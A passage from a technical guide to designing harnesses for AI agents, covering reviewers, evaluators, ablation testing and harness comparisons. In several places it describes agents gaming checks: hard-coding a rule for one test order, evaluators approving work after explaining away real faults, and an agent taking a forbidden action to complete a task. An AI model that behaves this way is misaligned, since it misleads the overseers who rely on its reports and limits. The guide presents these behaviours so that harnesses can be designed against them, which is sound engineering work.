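For example, the reviewer might report that the shop's new code leaves the customer ID empty for some orders. The author rejects this finding because the shop chose to leave the ID empty for guest orders. If the reviewer reports that refunds for those orders crash, the author fixes the crash.

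This filter also lets the author dismiss a real fault in its own work. The harness should therefore require a reason for each rejected finding and show severe ones to a person. A sensible compromise on context is to give the reviewer the requirements and the user's pinned limits, word for word, but not the conversation. Anthropic's checker similarly gets the requirements and the changed files without the author's history.

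### Reviewers that approve too soon

Anthropic names premature approval as the most significant failure of its checking sub-agents. The checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares the work correct. Anthropic recommends four remedies, shown here with examples from the shop:

| Remedy | Instruction to the checker |
|---|---|
| Concrete criteria | Run the full set of tests and report every failure. |
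| Several scenarios | Try an ordinary order, a guest order and an order with two returns. |
| Tests that should fail | Try to refund the same order twice, and confirm that the code refuses. |
| An explicit condition for approval | Do not approve the work until you have run every test. |

All four remedies are instructions, which the checker may not follow. The harness can search the checker's log for the command that runs the full tests, and reject an approval if the command is missing or any test failed. Better still, the harness can run the tests itself and give the checker the results, so that the checker can focus on what the tests don't cover.

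Anthropic says that more capable lead agents, such as those running on Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge a sub-agent's work directly, without a separate checker. It still recommends a checker when the lead agent is weaker, when checking requires special tools, or when the developer wants a checkpoint that the agent cannot skip.

### Separate generator and evaluator agents

In a 2026 post on harnesses for building whole apps, Anthropic describes having one agent, the generator, do the work and another, the evaluator, judge it. Agents that judged their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too generous at first, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

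The harness had three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner turned a short request into a full specification. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what "done" meant. They agreed on 27 criteria for one stage, the level editor of a program for making video games. The evaluator then used the running app in a browser, as a person would, and scored its functionality, visual design, code quality and product depth. If any score was below the minimum, the evaluator sent the work back with detailed faults.

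Anthropic gave the request for the game program to both this harness and a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's version looked plausible, but its characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. Each ran only once, and the harness's planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the evaluator.

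The evaluator also needed tuning. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the app. The developer read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from their own, changed the prompt and ran it again. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was now unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could do reliably alone, as the formula for the gain from a review would predict, but it still helped on harder ones. For example, in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record.

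### Endless loops, needless changes and work fitted to the test

A reviewer can nearly always find something more to say. Cognition's agents often go through several rounds of review and find new bugs each time. Yan admits this can take a while. In Jiang and colleagues' test, some loops stopped making progress altogether. Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one.

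Such repetition is a useful signal to stop. Among runs on the word-count tasks that were still failing after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 95% lower for runs full of repeated drafts than for runs with none, after adjusting for how close the drafts were to the target. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback made two models break out of the repetition more often, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. After a repeat, the harness can try one fresh context and then hand the work to a person.

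The right maximum number of rounds depends on the task. Success on the word-count tasks kept rising into the later rounds for several models, while tasks that required certain words improved mostly in the early rounds. An earlier version may also be better than the last one. When Anthropic's generator revised web page designs 5 to 15 times, the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle. The harness should save every version with its scores and return the best one.

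Extra rounds of review can also report faults that don't exist. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work a second time, after a new session had answered its questions about them. The second round reported about nine new false errors for every new real one. The work hadn't changed between rounds, so a review after a correction may be more productive. The result is still a good reason to use later rounds to check whether the agent fixed the reported faults, rather than to look for more.

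Models also reject correct code the first time they see it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected the correct one, and they made more misjudgments when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Yet an agent needs to be told the specific faults in its code to revise it. Jin and Chen propose testing the original code and the reviewer's fix side by side. A harness can then keep the original unless the fix passes a valid test that the original fails.

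The opposite danger is that the agent satisfies the check without doing the job. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist, the models fixed their work on the requirements they could see but still struggled with the rest. The wording of the criteria can have a similar effect. When Anthropic's design criteria included the phrase "museum quality", the designs began to converge on one look.

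In the shop, an agent that keeps failing a test with guest order 4417 could add a special rule for that order number. The test would pass, but every other guest would still have no refund. To prevent this, the harness can block edits to the test files and withhold some tests that use different orders until the end. If the harness gives the agent details of a failure in the withheld tests, those tests become part of the feedback, and the shop needs new ones for the final check.

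## Combining the methods and testing the result

An agent on a long task may need several of these methods, but each one adds text, code or model calls, and any of them can make the agent worse. A developer who adds five at once cannot tell which ones changed the success rate, so it is easier to start with the static setup and add one method at a time.

### One change per round

Each round goes like this:

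1. Run the current version several times on the test cases from the baseline, but keep some cases aside for the end.
2. Read the failed runs and write down the first mistake in each.
3. Group the mistakes and choose the commonest group, or a rarer one that does much more damage.
4. Add the one method that addresses it.
5. Run the same cases again and compare the results case by case.
6. Keep the method only if the improvement is worth its cost. Otherwise, remove it before trying another.

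When no group of mistakes is worth fixing any more, the developer runs the agent on the cases that were set aside. If it does much worse on them than on the test cases, the changes probably fit the test cases too closely.

The first mistake matters most because later ones often follow from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of one planning error that leads to four visible defects. Reading whole runs is tedious, but summaries seem to be a poor substitute. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote and tested new harnesses. On a text classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full logs of earlier attempts, 34.9% when it got scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it got only scores.

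The same study shows why it is risky to change two things at once. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the search began with a harness that solved 64.4%. The first two new versions each combined a bug fix with a prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The coding agent suspected the prompt, so it restored the old one and kept the fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%. The next three versions also scored below the original. The seventh version scored highest. It left the agent's loop unchanged and only added a list of the available files and software to the first prompt. The six earlier changes had all looked sensible but scored below the original, which is a good reason to remove a change unless it clearly helps.

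Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, describes similar rounds at LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Its coding agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread the code, decide it looked fine and stop without testing it. LangChain added instructions about testing and a hook that sends the agent back to verify its work when it tries to finish. It also added a reminder for the agent to reconsider its approach after repeatedly editing the same file.

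These and a few other changes raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. LangChain read the failures on the same tasks it used for the final score, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. The post doesn't report how much each change contributed.

### From symptom to method

| Symptom in the failed runs | Method to try first | If that isn't enough |
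|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know a convention. | A line in the context file | A skill that explains it in full |
| It forgets a rule late in the run. | A reminder when the rule applies | Code that checks or applies the rule |
| It takes a forbidden action. | A tool limit or a blocking hook | Narrower access for the account behind the tool |
| It confuses two similar tools. | Merging or renaming them | Different tools for each stage |
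| It loses track of the remaining steps. | A to-do list | A full plan, with triggers for replanning |
| It repeats an action that doesn't work. | A reminder to try something else | A pause, so that a person can decide |
| Its context is full of old results. | Clearing the old results | A sub-agent that does the reading |
| It stops before finishing. | A check in code before the run can end | A reviewer |
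| Its success varies from run to run, and a test can recognize success. | A retry after a failed test | Parallel branches |
| It fails the same way every time, even with the facts it needs. | A stronger model or more reasoning effort | Code or a person for that step |

Limits on irreversible actions are the exception to this procedure. The online shop should restrict its payment tool before the first run rather than wait until the agent has paid the wrong customer. After that, it makes sense to try changes to the wording and tools, then checks in code, and only then methods that need more model calls, such as sub-agents, reviewers and branches.

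*Agent Harness Engineering* has four similar pairs of problems and remedies. If an agent gets lost in a 40-step task, the remedy is to split the work between a planner and an executor. A to-do list is easier to try first, and it avoids a handoff in which the executor could lose information.

### Deciding whether a method pays

Suppose the shop runs 200 test conversations and 40 fail. In 18 of them, the agent stopped before it had dealt with everything the customer raised. The developer adds a check before the run can end, and the agent then stops early in only four. But total failures fall only from 40 to 31, because in five of the 14 runs that no longer stop early, the agent makes a different mistake. In a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, Jarmak finds that improving one part of a system frequently fails to improve the final outcome.

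Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, give a formula for the value that a method adds per run:

$$V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

$\Delta P$ is the rise in the success rate and $V$ is the value of a success. $\Delta F$ is the fall in the share of runs where the harness accepts a wrong result, $L$ is the loss from each accepted wrong result, and $\Delta C$ is the added cost. In the shop's test, nine of 200 conversations went from a wrong result that the harness accepted to a right one, so $\Delta P$ and $\Delta F$ are both 4.5 percentage points. If a success is worth $2, an accepted wrong result costs $10 and the check costs 4 cents, the method adds 50 cents of net value per conversation.

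In simulated customer service for a shop, Zhang and colleagues tested two methods that act on different terms of this formula. The first, a prewritten plan for each task, raised success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4) compared with an equally long text of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The second was a final check, in which the same model read up to the last eight messages and could reject the result. Because the check came after the work, it could not raise success, but it rejected 61% of wrong results and only 17% of right ones.

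About 60% of the results in that part of the test were wrong. Out of 100 results, the check would stop about 37 of the 60 wrong ones and hold back 7 of the 40 right ones. On its own, it prevented nearly as many false approvals as planning and checking together, for a twelfth of the added cost. A developer who copies the check should add the staff time for the 44 rejected cases to $\Delta C$, since the formula includes only the cost of running the agent.

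### A combined design, worked through

In Erik's combined design, a sub-agent first identifies the type of problem, and then its tools, system prompt and visible history all change. Erik gives no example, but the shop could use the design when a customer complains of being charged twice. The cause might be a duplicate payment, a hold that the bank will release, or an accidental second order.

1. The main agent starts a sub-agent and gives it the complaint and any limits that the customer has set.
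2. The sub-agent can read the customer's orders and the payment log, and it has a tool for reporting the type of problem. It can't propose a refund yet.
3. It finds two payments for one order and reports "duplicate payment", with both payment numbers.
4. The harness checks that both payments exist and belong to the same order. It then replaces the search tools with a tool for proposing a refund, loads the shop's rules on duplicate payments, and shortens 8,000 tokens of payment log to the two entries that matter.
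5. The sub-agent proposes to refund the second payment. The main agent receives the proposal and takes it through the usual approval.

To find out what each part contributes, the developer can compare the full design with versions that lack one part:

| Part | What it contributes | Version without it | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | Keeps the payment log out of the main conversation | The main agent goes through both stages itself | Later mistakes in the conversation, and total tokens |
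| Change of tools | Prevents a refund proposal before the cause is known | All tools available from the start | Refunds proposed for holds and accidental orders |
| Change of prompt | Gives only the rules for this type of problem | One prompt with the rules for all three types | Broken rules |
| Change of history | Removes entries that no longer matter | The full log stays in the context | Tokens, wrong payment numbers and missing facts |

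With 50 complaints and four attempts at each, these five versions take 1,000 runs. Testing all 16 combinations of the four parts would take 3,200.

The greatest risk in this design is a wrong classification, because the tools, prompt and history will then all support the wrong solution. If the sub-agent classifies a share $q$ of problems correctly and solves a share $s$ of those, its success rate is about $qs$. Suppose it solves 95% of the problems it classifies correctly, and a static setup solves 85% of all problems. The combined design is then better only if the sub-agent classifies more than about 89% of problems correctly ($0.85/0.95$). The sub-agent should therefore be able to report "unclear" and return to the first stage with the full log restored.

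### What to measure when removing a part

A part of the system can be useful even if removing it doesn't change the success rate. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), the agent completed the same share of tasks without the code that approves actions, but it followed the rules less often because it sometimes took a forbidden action to finish a task.

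It also helps to count the specific error that a part is meant to prevent. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), the agent's memory was meant to stop it from repeating observations whose results it already knew. When the researchers removed the memory, the number of tasks with at least three such repetitions rose from 14 to 48.

Removing one part at a time can still mislead when two parts do the same job. If both the prompt and the tools prevent early refunds, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both would allow them. The developer should test removing both before deleting either. The effects of separate removals also can't simply be added up. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), the average score fell from 83.1 to 73.4, 77.3 or 79.5, depending on which of three parts was removed. Each result applies only to a harness that still has the other two.

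### How the methods interfere

Erik's design loses the prompt cache's discount only once, because it changes the tools, prompt and history together.

Rules can disappear in the same step. If the prompt for duplicate payments replaces the whole system prompt, it also removes the shop's rule to discuss only this customer's orders. The harness can prevent this by building each stage's prompt from the shared rules plus instructions specific to that stage. A sub-agent's brief needs the shared rules too.

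A plan can also conflict with a reminder. In the shop's database migration, the harness stops the agent when it finds guest orders without a customer ID. The to-do list still contains "Delete the email column", so when the agent pauses to ask a person, the harness reminds it to finish that item. The harness should mark the item as blocked and send no reminders about it.

If the person then decides to keep the email column, a reviewer still using the original plan will report the column as a fault, and the agent may delete it to satisfy the review. The harness should keep the current plan in one place with a version number, use that copy for both the reminders and the reviews, and discard any review based on an older version.

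Lee and colleagues' logs contain a real case of interference. Their starting harness showed the agent a checklist before it could finish. But running any command to check its work canceled the agent's request to finish, so it got the checklist again. Some runs spent 15 to 40 or more extra steps this way after solving the task. When the coding agent removed the lines that caused the repetition, the score fell below that of the original harness, so a fix needs testing even when the diagnosis is convincing.

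An agent's settings can also conflict with its time limit. LangChain's agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest reasoning effort throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% when it used the next level down. The final version used the highest level for planning and verification and the lower level for the work in between.

### One model in eight harnesses

For *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications about harnesses for coding agents. The post cites a test in which one model passed 68% to 88% of 25 tasks, depending on the harness, and calls this "about the only thing anyone has properly measured".

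The test comes from *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026* (Dash, 2026), a post from Composio. All eight harnesses used Composio's hosted tools. Dash ran the model Kimi K3 on tasks in business applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets, so the result doesn't cover coding. Automatic checks examined the final state of each application.

The result is also less certain than Zaninotto suggests. Each harness had one scored run on each of the 25 tasks. Oh My Pi, the best harness, passed 22 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 96%. Codex, the worst, passed 17, with an interval of about 48% to 83%.

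All eight harnesses passed the same 12 tasks and failed the same three, so they differed on only ten. Oh My Pi passed all ten and Codex passed five. If two equally good harnesses disagree on five tasks, all five will favor the same harness about 6% of the time. But Oh My Pi and Codex were the best and worst of the eight harnesses Dash compared, and some gap between best and worst is expected even if all eight are equally good. If every harness had the same chance of passing a given task, equal to the share of the eight that passed it, the gap would still be five tasks or more about one time in five.

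The cost differences are harder to dismiss. A successful task cost an estimated $0.46 with Hermes Agent and $1.96 with Claude Code, although Claude Code and Codex ran another company's model.

It is also useful to read the failed runs, not just their scores. One task was to analyze ten quarters of subscription data. Kimi Code stopped after five tool calls, having found 222 of 354 new subscriptions, while the harnesses that passed made 14 to 27 calls. A check that the agent had read every quarter could have caught this. On another task, the failed runs made as many as 27 calls, more than any successful run, so telling the agent to work longer would probably not have helped.

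### Larger comparisons

*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 realistic work tasks. No harness was best for all ten models in the general tests, and the share of tasks GLM-5.3 fully completed varied by 13.5 percentage points between harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) is a good example of how to design such a test. It ran each task four times with each combination of model and harness, for a total of 35,472 attempts in its main comparison.

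The best harness for one model can be a poor choice for another. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on hard command-line tasks when both ran in OpenHands, but lost in the other three configurable harnesses, by as much as 30 points in the small harness Pi. A vendor's own harness wasn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, but Codex wasn't GPT's best on any of them.

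Other tests found smaller differences between harnesses. GitHub compared its own Copilot harness with the model vendors' harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and results for the same model differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. The research institute imec ran three coding harnesses with default settings and got success rates between 44% and 53%.

Public leaderboards make the harness look more important. Lee and colleagues list Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode, although they could not reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. *How good is your harness?* estimates that choosing the best harness raises the score on this benchmark about as much as choosing the best model. But several teams tune their harnesses to these 89 tasks, so the scores probably overstate how much the harness matters for other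 work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also finds large differences between harnesses on the leaderboard, but newer models still generally rank above older ones.

Lee and colleagues' search found a harness that solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the best harness the search started from. The difference is one or two tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final score. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested Meta-Harness with two smaller models. It solved one more task than the benchmark's standard harness with Qwen3.5-35B and four fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash.

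### Which parts help which models

Comparisons of whole harnesses can't identify which part made the difference. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with removable parts and tested it with four open models. The full version had a plan that the agent kept up to date, separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and automatic shortening of the history. The table shows the share of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per bug:

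| Model | Full version | Without the plan | Shell instead of file tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success. With the plan, 28% of that model's runs ended before it edited anything, compared with 69% without it. For the two strongest models, the plan had little effect on success but cut the cost by about 30%, mainly because the agent did less checking after editing the code.

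The largest Nemotron model fixed more bugs with only a shell than with the full set of tools, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral fixed about as many bugs as Nemotron when both had the full set of tools, but its score fell 23 points with only a shell. In a third of its shell-only runs, it never edited a file. Overall ability is therefore a poor guide to how much structure a model needs. The type of task matters too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where most of the work happens in a shell, Mistral scored higher without the extra tools, though the difference could be due to chance.

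Shortening the history helped mainly when the context window was small. It raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 36 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by only 3 points with 128,000. A tool for recovering deleted results did not help, and the stronger models almost never used it.

These are not the strongest current models, and each result comes from one run per task. Still, the shell-only result is a good reason to include a minimal harness in the comparison whenever the developer changes models.

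### Removing structure as models improve

Parts of a harness can become unnecessary when the model changes, as happened with Anthropic's harness for building whole apps. In an earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic had the harness start a fresh context and pass on a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to warn that the assumptions built into a harness can become outdated.

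The developer first tried to simplify the app harness by cutting it back radically and trying several new ideas at once. The results got worse, and the reason was unclear. Removing one part at a time worked better. Without the stages, Opus 4.6 still built an app coherently for over two hours. The developer kept the planner because without it the agent started building immediately and produced an app with fewer features.

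Trivedy expects the same for LangChain's checks and reminders, which "will almost surely dissolve over time". There is some precedent. LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, told VentureBeat that developers once needed fixed sequences of steps because models couldn't run reliably in a loop. His example is AutoGPT, a very popular project that faded quickly. It had the same basic design as today's best agents, but the models were not yet good enough.

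HarnessBridge gives this view partial support. It is a small trained model that decides which parts of the history the main model sees and can reject unproductive actions. Wang and colleagues compared it with the standard harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Success, standard harness | Success, HarnessBridge | Reduction in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% | 22.5% | 91% |
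| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 53.9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.3% | 57.3% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 65.2% | 27% |

The two weakest models each solved four more tasks with the harness, while the other three solved one more or none. Even the models that solved no more tasks used fewer tokens, and GPT-5.4 used far fewer. So a harness can be worth using to save tokens even when it doesn't raise the success rate. But a harness that intervenes too much can lower the success rate. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 61.5% to 56.7% when HarnessBridge rejected actions more strictly.

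Others expect harness design to remain important. Anthropic's developer argues that the range of useful designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to harder tasks. For example, the evaluator still helped on the harder builds. Chase also argues that better models alone are not enough, though his company, LangChain, sells software for building harnesses.

Both views are plausible because a harness does two jobs. Some parts make up for a model's weaknesses, and developers should expect to delete many of them. Other parts enforce decisions that belong to the developer or the user, such as who may approve a refund. When the shop changes models, it should test whether the agent still needs its to-do list, reminders and reviewer. It should keep the limits on the payment tool even if the new model passes every test without them.
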